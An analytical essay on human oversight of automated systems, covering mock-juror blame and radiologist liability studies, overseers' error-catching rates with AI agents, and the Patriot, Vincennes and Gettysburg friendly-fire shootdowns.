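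Blame first assigned to a machine can also shift to people outside the organisation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About 36% of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the AI's user and the company that deployed it. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its fault moved to the victim or the user.

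That range is wide, and the method of measuring blame may exaggerate the shift. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research on human-like AI in which participants blamed the company less when they had to divide blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Awad and colleagues used separate ratings, so this problem does not explain their result.

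### Overseers without a choice

Overseers may see their own responsibility differently from the people who judge them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to monitor an autonomous delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants had seven seconds to choose from a list of six actions. A simulated AI blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever participants did, so that everyone had a crash to judge.

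Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, but they did not hold the developer more responsible than the other groups did. Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

People felt as responsible when they had two actions to choose from as when they had six. Faas and colleagues warn that this could tempt designers to offer "pseudo-choices", which make overseers feel responsible without giving them real influence. The group with one action made the best decisions, because the option the AI left them was always the right one when a right one existed, and more options only added chances to make a mistake.

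The experiment measured how overseers felt, not whether a jury would excuse them. The manual-mode studies suggest that outsiders would be less forgiving, since participants blamed people who had an option in theory but no time to use it.

### The penalty for overriding a correct AI

Mock-juror studies of radiologists ask what a human should do to avoid liability once an AI is involved. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for a missed brain bleed:

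| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | nearly 75% |

It may be reasonable to judge a doctor more harshly for ignoring a correct warning, but the jurors knew the warning was correct, while a radiologist has to decide without knowing. Agreeing with the AI is therefore the safer choice for the doctor. If both are wrong, the AI's mistake makes the doctor's look more excusable, especially when jurors know that the AI is fallible.

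The wider medical evidence also favours agreeing with the AI, though less strongly. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. Each read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

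When the AI recommended standard care, Americans rated a doctor who accepted its advice 5.45 and one who rejected it 4.74. Part of this gap reflects the departure from standard care. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose, whether or not it was standard. Among German laypeople, the difference was 0.30 points for the standard dose and close to zero for the nonstandard one. German physicians, who act as expert witnesses in such cases, also thought rejecting standard advice was less reasonable than accepting it.

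These results replicate the American findings in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and weaken an older worry that malpractice law would stop doctors from following AI. The greater danger may be that doctors follow it too readily. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too ...". Patients then undergo unnecessary tests. Fear of liability therefore discourages the corrections that overseers are meant to make.

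A change in procedure can reduce the penalty. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Of the 142 jurors told that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (75%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (53%) among jurors told that the radiologist had also read the scan beforehand without the AI.

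The patient in the story suffered the same brain damage with or without the extra reading. In a real hospital, the extra reading might improve care, since the radiologist would form an opinion before the AI could influence it. A hospital that requires two readings could be trying to avoid lawsuits, catch more errors, or both.

### From incentive to motive

The blame experiments provide fairly good evidence that a human's involvement can reduce the blame on a machine's maker, though the size of the effect varies and at least one study found no drop in blame for the AI itself. The radiology studies do not test this, because their jurors judged only the doctor. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate together, whereas most of these participants spent a few minutes on an invented case. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* acknowledges that its vignettes changed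 the AI's function, the human's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

Even a perfect vignette experiment could not show that institutions keep humans in place to shift blame. The participants were not hospital managers or car executives, and nobody asked such people what they knew about public blame or whether it influenced their decisions. An institution could learn from its own lawsuits who tends to get blamed, but showing that it had would require evidence from the institution.

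Hospitals, at least, will find it harder to claim they didn't know how their workflows affect liability. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the two-reading study, told Penn State that such findings are vital for hospitals choosing AI products and workflows. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but lowers liability when a radiologist misses something. This advice could help explain procedures hospitals adopt from now on, but not the ones they already had.

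### How many errors overseers catch

Doubts about overseers' performance predate AI agents. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people could not do what the policies required. He argued that such policies let vendors and agencies evade accountability for the harm their algorithms cause. He proposed that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and obtain public approval, before adopting an algorithm. Green noted a counterexample from child welfare, and more recent experiments have also had mixed results.

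*Looks Fine to Me* reports a controlled experiment in which 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that failed the automatic checks in two, and made a silent error that passed them in two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

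Experts did about as well in *EduPanel* (2026), where they reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person working with a team of AI agents on three real laboratory experiments. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These figures leave out any errors that everyone missed, because none were planted. The agents caught many of their own mistakes by examining code and logs, but the human noticed results that made no scientific sense. In one case the agents had drifted towards measuring the wrong structure in the sample, and they found the cause only after the human pointed this out.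 A low catch rate can therefore understate the value of an overseer who catches errors the machine would have missed.

### What helped overseers

Gaube and colleagues argue that catching errors depends on how detectable they are and how capable the overseer is. The programming experiment supports both points. Participants readily noticed errors that made the checks fail. Of the silent errors, beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

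Time and feedback may also help people catch errors. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although they probably spent some of the extra time fixing the error. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of that improvement.

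Alertness seems to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit Hawley's doubts that people can stay vigilant through long uneventful stretches.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual list of the agent's steps, they missed small but important errors. People using a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An institution that judges its oversight by how confident its overseers feel could easily be misled.

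Even a low catch rate can justify paying an overseer. For a deployer unable to shift its losses, the liability model put the threshold at 5.6% of errors. The person who detected 12% of the laboratory agents' errors would exceed that, provided false alarms cost little.

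## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the rules that followed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews overseeing the US Army's Patriot missile batteries failed to catch two errors that killed three coalition airmen. Army tests had already shown that the system could misidentify what its radar was tracking. The case therefore helps us judge motives, because we can compare what commanders did when they had only warnings with what they did after the deaths.

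### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

In automatic mode, Patriot fires without an operator's approval, which semi-automatic mode requires. The operator can still abort a missile in flight, but Hawley says there are few other chances to influence an engagement once the computer has begun it.

Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once someone gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. This was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. Patriot operates lower down, in crowded airspace, where objects on the radar are much harder to identify. Hawley calls its software too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning it copes badly with unusual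 or ambiguous cases.

When the Army brought Patriot into service in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraq's Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an interception. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in which Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft, but it shot none down, and the Army left the war confident in the system.

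In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper applying research on human attention and automation to air defence. He urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, and says he "got nowhere". The Army later shortened operators' training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

The evidence that Hawley foresaw the problem comes mainly from Hawley himself, and the Army did not publish the paper until 2005. But there were other warnings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying objects. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found a related weakness in "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a system in which aircraft automatically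 answer a coded radio signal to show they are friendly. The encrypted version had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it.

### The Tornado

Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

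Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the pilot began to descend. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. A symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them.

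The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit, so its crew did not know the aircraft was failing to identify itself. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The Patriot crew fired, and the missile killed both airmen instantly.

The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to think, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure is probably better because its investigators had the flight recorder and witness statements, though the two figures may measure different intervals. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

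But the crew had little to help them use that minute well. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, argue that an operator needs to understand how the system works and where it fails, know the surrounding situation, and be able to question its output. The crew that shot down the Tornado was badly placed to do any of these.

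According to the British account, the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves, so a rule requiring human approval for every shot would not have saved the Tornado.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They improvised a way to put a human back in the loop by telling batteries to set their launchers to standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready again, so an order to make launchers ready became, in effect, an order to fire.

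Meanwhile, coalition pilots were growing wary of Patriot. On 25 March a battery's radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile that disabled the radar without hurting anyone. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), citing a history of the air war, quotes another pilot's relief that there was now one less radar to target them. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, had written about flying routes that would "steer you clear of the army's Patriot batteries".

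A reporter travelling with one Patriot battery described operators who could not tell whether the missiles on their screens were real, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

On 2 April, White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile but did find White's aircraft, and White became the third airman to die.

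Central Command, which ran the war, published a summary of its investigation that differs from this account. According to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, the investigation found that a battery and the coordination centre had both mistaken the jet itself for a missile. The two accounts may be compatible. Ding describes how Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks, so the jet could have given rise to the false missile.

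The accounts disagree more seriously about intent. In *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the same summary, the command centre's staff believed they had to launch an interceptor quickly. If so, readying the launchers was a decision to fire, and the people who took the second look saw the same false missile as the computer. If Hawley is right, the interceptor launched before anyone took the second look. In both versions, the safeguard added a human step without giving anyone better information.

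### Counting the errors

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, because he includes the F-16 incident. The Defense Science Board also lists three incidents but describes the third as an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery. Both the board and the Army's own report, as summarised by the Arms Control Association, count nine engagements against Iraqi missiles. Two in 11 is therefore the better figure for how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

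Even this figure depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy launches. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. If it had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have made up only 0.2% of its engagements. An automatic mode with the same accuracy could thus look very safe during the heavy missile attack its designers had in mind and very dangerous in Iraq, where there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile engaged.

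### What changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units, withdrew their engagement authority, the right to order a weapon to fire. Even in self-defence, a crew now needed specific permission from an Air Force controller for every shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so the rule effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

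The investigations treated the people involved in the two shootdowns differently. Central Command found that the crew who hit the Tornado had followed their procedures and rules in "perceived self-defense". American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and that nobody faced charges or discipline. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and showed hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

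The tactical director looks like one of Elish's moral crumple zones, but the Army board also criticised the Army itself. It described a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". This suggests that the Army was not only looking for someone to blame, although much of the criticism was in classified reports.

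The Army also changed the equipment, adding a feature called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, as Hawley explains in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). This served the same purpose as the standby order but kept launchers ready. New procedures added oversight from the command post, and the Army gradually moved away from fully automatic operation.

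The Army made less progress in training the crews. Instructors added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but the courses did not get much longer. Hawley's team demonstrated training based on repeated practice with difficult cases. Units could then buy the additional training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method, which the team considered more important. The Army also kept routinely reassigning operators before they became proficient.

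In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq, and Hawley reports that simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software still largely omitted the human problems and the poor training. Several years later, the Pentagon's director of operational testing said that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

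### Warnings, deaths and the price of caution

The order of events supports the idea that fear of friendly fire drove the tighter rules. Near misses, test results and Hawley's paper had not persuaded the Army to restrict automatic mode. The loss of one allied aircraft led commanders to put launchers on standby, and the loss of an American one led the Air Force to take away the right to fire.

The deaths were also new evidence that the machine was unreliable. Commanders may discount a test because its conditions seem artificial, or a near miss because the system might have corrected itself, but they cannot easily dismiss a destroyed aircraft. The Army had ignored the warnings, while the Air Force imposed the strictest rule. The contrast may partly reflect the Air Force's responsibility for the air campaign, including the safety of coalition aircraft, rather than a change of mind within one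 institution. All the victims belonged to the coalition, so the case cannot show how commanders would have reacted to the deaths of people outside it. The Iranian airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 provides that comparison.

The most drastic step in the new rules moved the decision to fire to a higher level. If commanders had mainly wanted human overseers to correct the machine, we would expect them to have invested heavily in the crews' skill and information instead. Moving the decision had some merit, since the Air Force's controllers were better placed than an isolated battery to know where friendly aircraft were. But it did not help the crew recognise a false missile, and it was of little use if a real one arrived before anyone could call the controller.

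The restriction also gave up little protection at the time. Before it took effect, Patriot had engaged nine missiles, probably destroying all of them, and killed three airmen. If the new rule had applied from the start and prevented every launch, it would have saved the three airmen but led to more deaths overall if the nine missiles had killed more than three people between them. One Scud had killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. Not every missile hits a crowded building, but a near-total ban would have been very risky while Iraq was still firing at defended areas.

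After 2 April there were no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the Air Force never found out how much harm its caution could have caused. Hawley calls this luck. The caution protected pilots, but ground troops would have suffered much of the harm. We therefore know that the Air Force would give up Patriot's protection when it needed little of it, but not whether it would have done so under heavy attack.

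In *Controlling armed robots* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley expects accidents with armed robots to surprise military leaders, who will then look for scapegoats and impose rules so restrictive that the weapon is no longer useful. He drew this pattern from Patriot, so Patriot is not independent evidence for it. The pattern does describe how an institution can move from too little human control to a near ban without ever preparing people to supervise the machine.

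### Was software procurement at fault?

Ding traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the deployment to Iraq. American military software usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials fixed the requirements, a contractor designed and built the system, and operators gave feedback only during final testing. By then, redesigning anything important was expensive and slow.

He argues that this causes accidents in three ways. Developers produce confusing displays and controls because they have not watched operators at work. They miss hazards that arise from how people actually use the system. Even when testing reveals a hazard, they may leave it because it is too late to rework the design.

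Patriot offers examples of each. Hawley told Ding that an early interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money. The Dhahran disaster came from a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system so long without restarting it. IFF's poor performance was a known hazard that nobody fixed.

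Ding's account is a serious alternative to the theory that the Army kept humans at the controls to take the blame. It holds that the crews had a hopeless job because engineers automated what they could and left the rest to people without checking whether anyone could do it, which could happen without anyone wanting a scapegoat. Bode and Watts reach a similar conclusion about air defence generally, writing that operators are "unintentionally, set up to fail".

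Ding also doubts that better training would have made much difference, since even experienced operators would have had little time to overrule the system and little information to go on. He is probably right about the information, but his argument about time is weaker for the Tornado. The British inquiry thought a short delay would probably have prevented the launch, and it blamed training that emphasised quick reactions over recognising false alarms.

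Procurement also explains only part of what happened. The waterfall model did not force the Army to reduce training after 1991 or to abandon its own guidance against automatic mode. Nor does it explain why the Air Force took away engagement authority when it did. Ding relies on Hawley for much of the Patriot evidence, so their agreement is not fully independent. He studies three accidents involving waterfall software and one success, a program built with a more flexible method that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. He does not include comparable waterfall systems that avoided accidents, so his cases cannot show how much the method raises the risk.

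His argument is most convincing on why human oversight was so poor, and explains less about why commanders later tightened it. The two accounts are compatible. Procurement can accidentally produce an overseer in name only, and an institution can then leave that person in place because nothing bad enough has happened to its own people.

### Kuwait, March 2026

In 2026, friendly fire over Kuwait again raised suspicions about automated air defences. Three American F-15E fighters went down there on 2 March, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official American statement, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

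"Air defences" can include fighter aircraft, but early suspicion fell on ground-based missile batteries. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* discussed the losses as a warning about AI and systems such as Patriot, while acknowledging a new *Wall Street Journal* report that attributed them to a Kuwaiti fighter. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relates that the newspaper's sources, three people familiar with initial accounts, said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three American jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that *Air & Space Forces Magazine* had a similar account from its own unnamed sources.

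These reports are plausible but unconfirmed. In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that data from the US Congressional Research Service listed the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. No final inquiry into the cause appears to be public.

If the reports are correct, the shootdowns are little evidence about automated missile batteries, because a human pilot fired on the three friendly aircraft and a rule requiring a human to approve each shot would not have prevented them. The American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026 was also shot down by another aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). A force that wants to protect its own pilots therefore has good reason to improve identification as well as human control. The British inquiry concluded that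 a single reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the aircraft's destruction.

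## Aegis: the Vincennes, the Gettysburg and who answered for them

The US Navy's Aegis air defence system can fire without a human's approval, as Patriot can, but the Navy trains its crews to leave less to the machine. Human decisions led to its two best-known shootdowns. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* destroyed an American fighter in 2024. The *Vincennes* killed foreign civilians and the *Gettysburg* nearly killed American airmen, so we can also use the cases to ask whether a military reacts differently when the victims are its own people.

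### Who decides when an Aegis ship fires

Aegis connects a ship's radar to computers that track aircraft and missiles, display them to the crew and guide the ship's own missiles. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, explain that crews adjust its automation by switching on sets of rules called "doctrines". With none switched on, sailors themselves label each radar track friendly, unknown or hostile. Some doctrines let the computer assign those labels from an aircraft's position, speed, course and reply to an IFF signal. Under "Auto SM", the computer picks out threats but leaves the firing to the crew. Under "Auto-Special", it fires at anything that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it. These two settings correspond to Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

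A ship's captain answers for what it fires at. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), only Captain Will Rogers and his tactical action officer could authorise a launch on the *Vincennes*. Rogers turned the firing key himself, so he was fully in the loop. But he did not usually read the aircraft data. He relied on an air-defence adviser beside him, who relied on sailors at other consoles.

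### The Stark and the pressure to fire first

A human check can also fail because people do not fire. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew had not engaged the ship's defences, and 37 sailors died.

The fate of the *Stark*, which did not carry Aegis, influenced later captains. Commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their people. Another order read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

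The Air Force's response to the Patriot shootdowns made it harder to fire, while the response to the *Stark* made it easier. Both protected American forces from the threat that had just killed some of them, so concern for one's own side does not always produce more restraint. After the *Stark*, anyone in the Gulf whom a nervous crew might mistake for an attacker was at greater risk.

The Navy had prepared its ships less well to recognise civilian aircraft. Twelve commercial air routes crossed the southern Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz, but each American ship had only one radio for civilian frequencies. Ships kept that radio tuned to the distress channel, and retuning it could take an hour. On 8 June 1988 an American warship ordered a British Airways flight to turn, which led to a near miss with another airliner and then to an embassy apology. Headquarters first sent its ships airline schedules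 on 28 June, five days before the *Vincennes* fired.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July, the *Vincennes* and another American warship were fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired at the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. During the fight the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. It climbed normally within its air corridor and transmitted the code air traffic control had assigned it.

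Under a standing order, American ships labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An operator on the *Vincennes* then announced that one of these aircraft, an airliner, was an F-14 fighter, because his IFF equipment had briefly shown a military code that Iranian F-14s used. The investigators thought the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the equipment did not automatically follow it and kept sending signals to the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day could have let a reply travel much further than usual. Aegis itself recorded only the airliner's code.

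The crew had chances to correct the mistake. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor checked the flight schedule but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the time zones were confusing. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. But one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the crew was turning the ship so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks. The *Vincennes* broadcast repeated warnings but got no answer. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the investigators thought the airline pilots were probably not listening to the distress channel.

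Rogers told his headquarters that he intended to fire at an F-14 if it came within 20 nautical miles. Headquarters agreed, provided he warned it first, but had no time to check what the aircraft was. This step resembled the approval from above that the Air Force later required for Patriot. It added a second decision-maker, who knew only what the ship had told him.

Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. From when it was about 15 miles away, an operator repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, but Aegis showed it climbing through 11,000 and then 12,000 feet. Rogers's adviser could have checked this on his own console but passed the false report on. Rogers turned the firing key about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft. Two missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

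The frigate USS *Sides*, some 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and would not pass close to his ship, and some of his crew thought it was an airliner. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gun battle, but he and those crew members interpreted the evidence correctly at the time, with less advanced equipment.

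### Why the crew thought the airliner was diving

Navy medical specialists blamed "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit new information to what they already expect, in this case an attack. The investigators also suggested that an operator might have read out the aircraft's decreasing distance, which others mistook for its altitude.

*Machine Failing*, Ding's study of military software, describes another possibility. Aegis had replaced the airliner's original track number with one assigned by the *Sides*. The old number then went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about the American aircraft, which was descending.

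The investigators ruled out two aircraft sharing the airliner's new number, but operators could still have been confused by its old one. The investigators' timeline shows that one operator briefly called up the old number and would have seen an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Another recalled the airliner flying at 445 knots, although its real speed was about 380. The similar speeds make the theory harder to dismiss, though they may be a coincidence, and the old number left the system shortly before the final reports of a descent.

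Better displays would have helped, whichever explanation is right. The large screens that Rogers watched could not show altitude, and the smaller ones did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, told Ding that in the 1970s he had argued for an indicator of climb or descent until he was "literally screaming" at his boss. RCA's managers had reasonable objections, including limited screen space and the risk of overwhelming the crew with information. After the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended examining the idea.

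Aegis might have done better alone. The investigators wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on its data. An automatic rule loaded that day would have labelled fast aircraft as assumed enemies, but only at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed.

But people write such rules, and a broader one could have led to an attack on the airliner without anyone checking the evidence. Kahn and colleagues also overstate Aegis's performance when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe pointed out that Aegis was not designed to recognise types of aircraft. It provided accurate evidence, and the crew had to judge what the aircraft was. The case is therefore a better argument for showing people the evidence clearly than for removing them from the decision.

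### Who answered for 290 deaths

The first official account was wrong, and its errors made the shootdown look more justified. Crowe had said that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Navy's investigation contradicted him on all three points, which counts against the idea that the investigation was simply a cover-up.

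The investigation protected Aegis's reputation. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, naval leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, until leaked findings blamed the crew. This looks like a moral crumple zone. Ding notes that the official report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

Yet the crew largely escaped punishment. The investigators found no negligent or culpable conduct and concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the investigators faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not verifying what he told the captain. In a covering memo to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the defense secretary told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, apparently of Lustig. Rogers stayed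 in command until 1989 and later received a medal for his service as captain.

Although the crew's mistakes explained the disaster, Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. The military thus shielded the crew as well as Aegis from blame, which was easier because the victims were outsiders.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported in August 1988 that the United States would offer compensation to the victims' families. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead, without accepting legal liability.

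In response to the deaths, Central Command's chief said he would correct the guidance to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. He also proposed studying how stress affects crews, and Crowe called for clearer displays. But Crowe argued that captains must have "some latitude" to fire on uncertain evidence, and he was unlikely to recommend otherwise after the attack on the *Stark*.

### The Gettysburg, December 2024

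On 22 December 2024, the *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired at both. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times reports that the crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, and that a watch officer responsible for the group took almost five minutes to order a halt.

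The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarizes the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025. The investigation found that the ship's IFF equipment and Link 16, the datalink through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed repeatedly during the deployment. Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and the sailors on duty did not know that IFF was not working. The *Gettysburg* had also reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

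The *Gettysburg* commanded the group's air defences but had sailed with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. According to Air Force Times, its crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Having a human in the loop did not prevent a disastrous mistake on either ship. A person decided to fire in both cases, after the *Vincennes*'s crew disregarded working equipment and the *Gettysburg*'s crew trusted faulty equipment.

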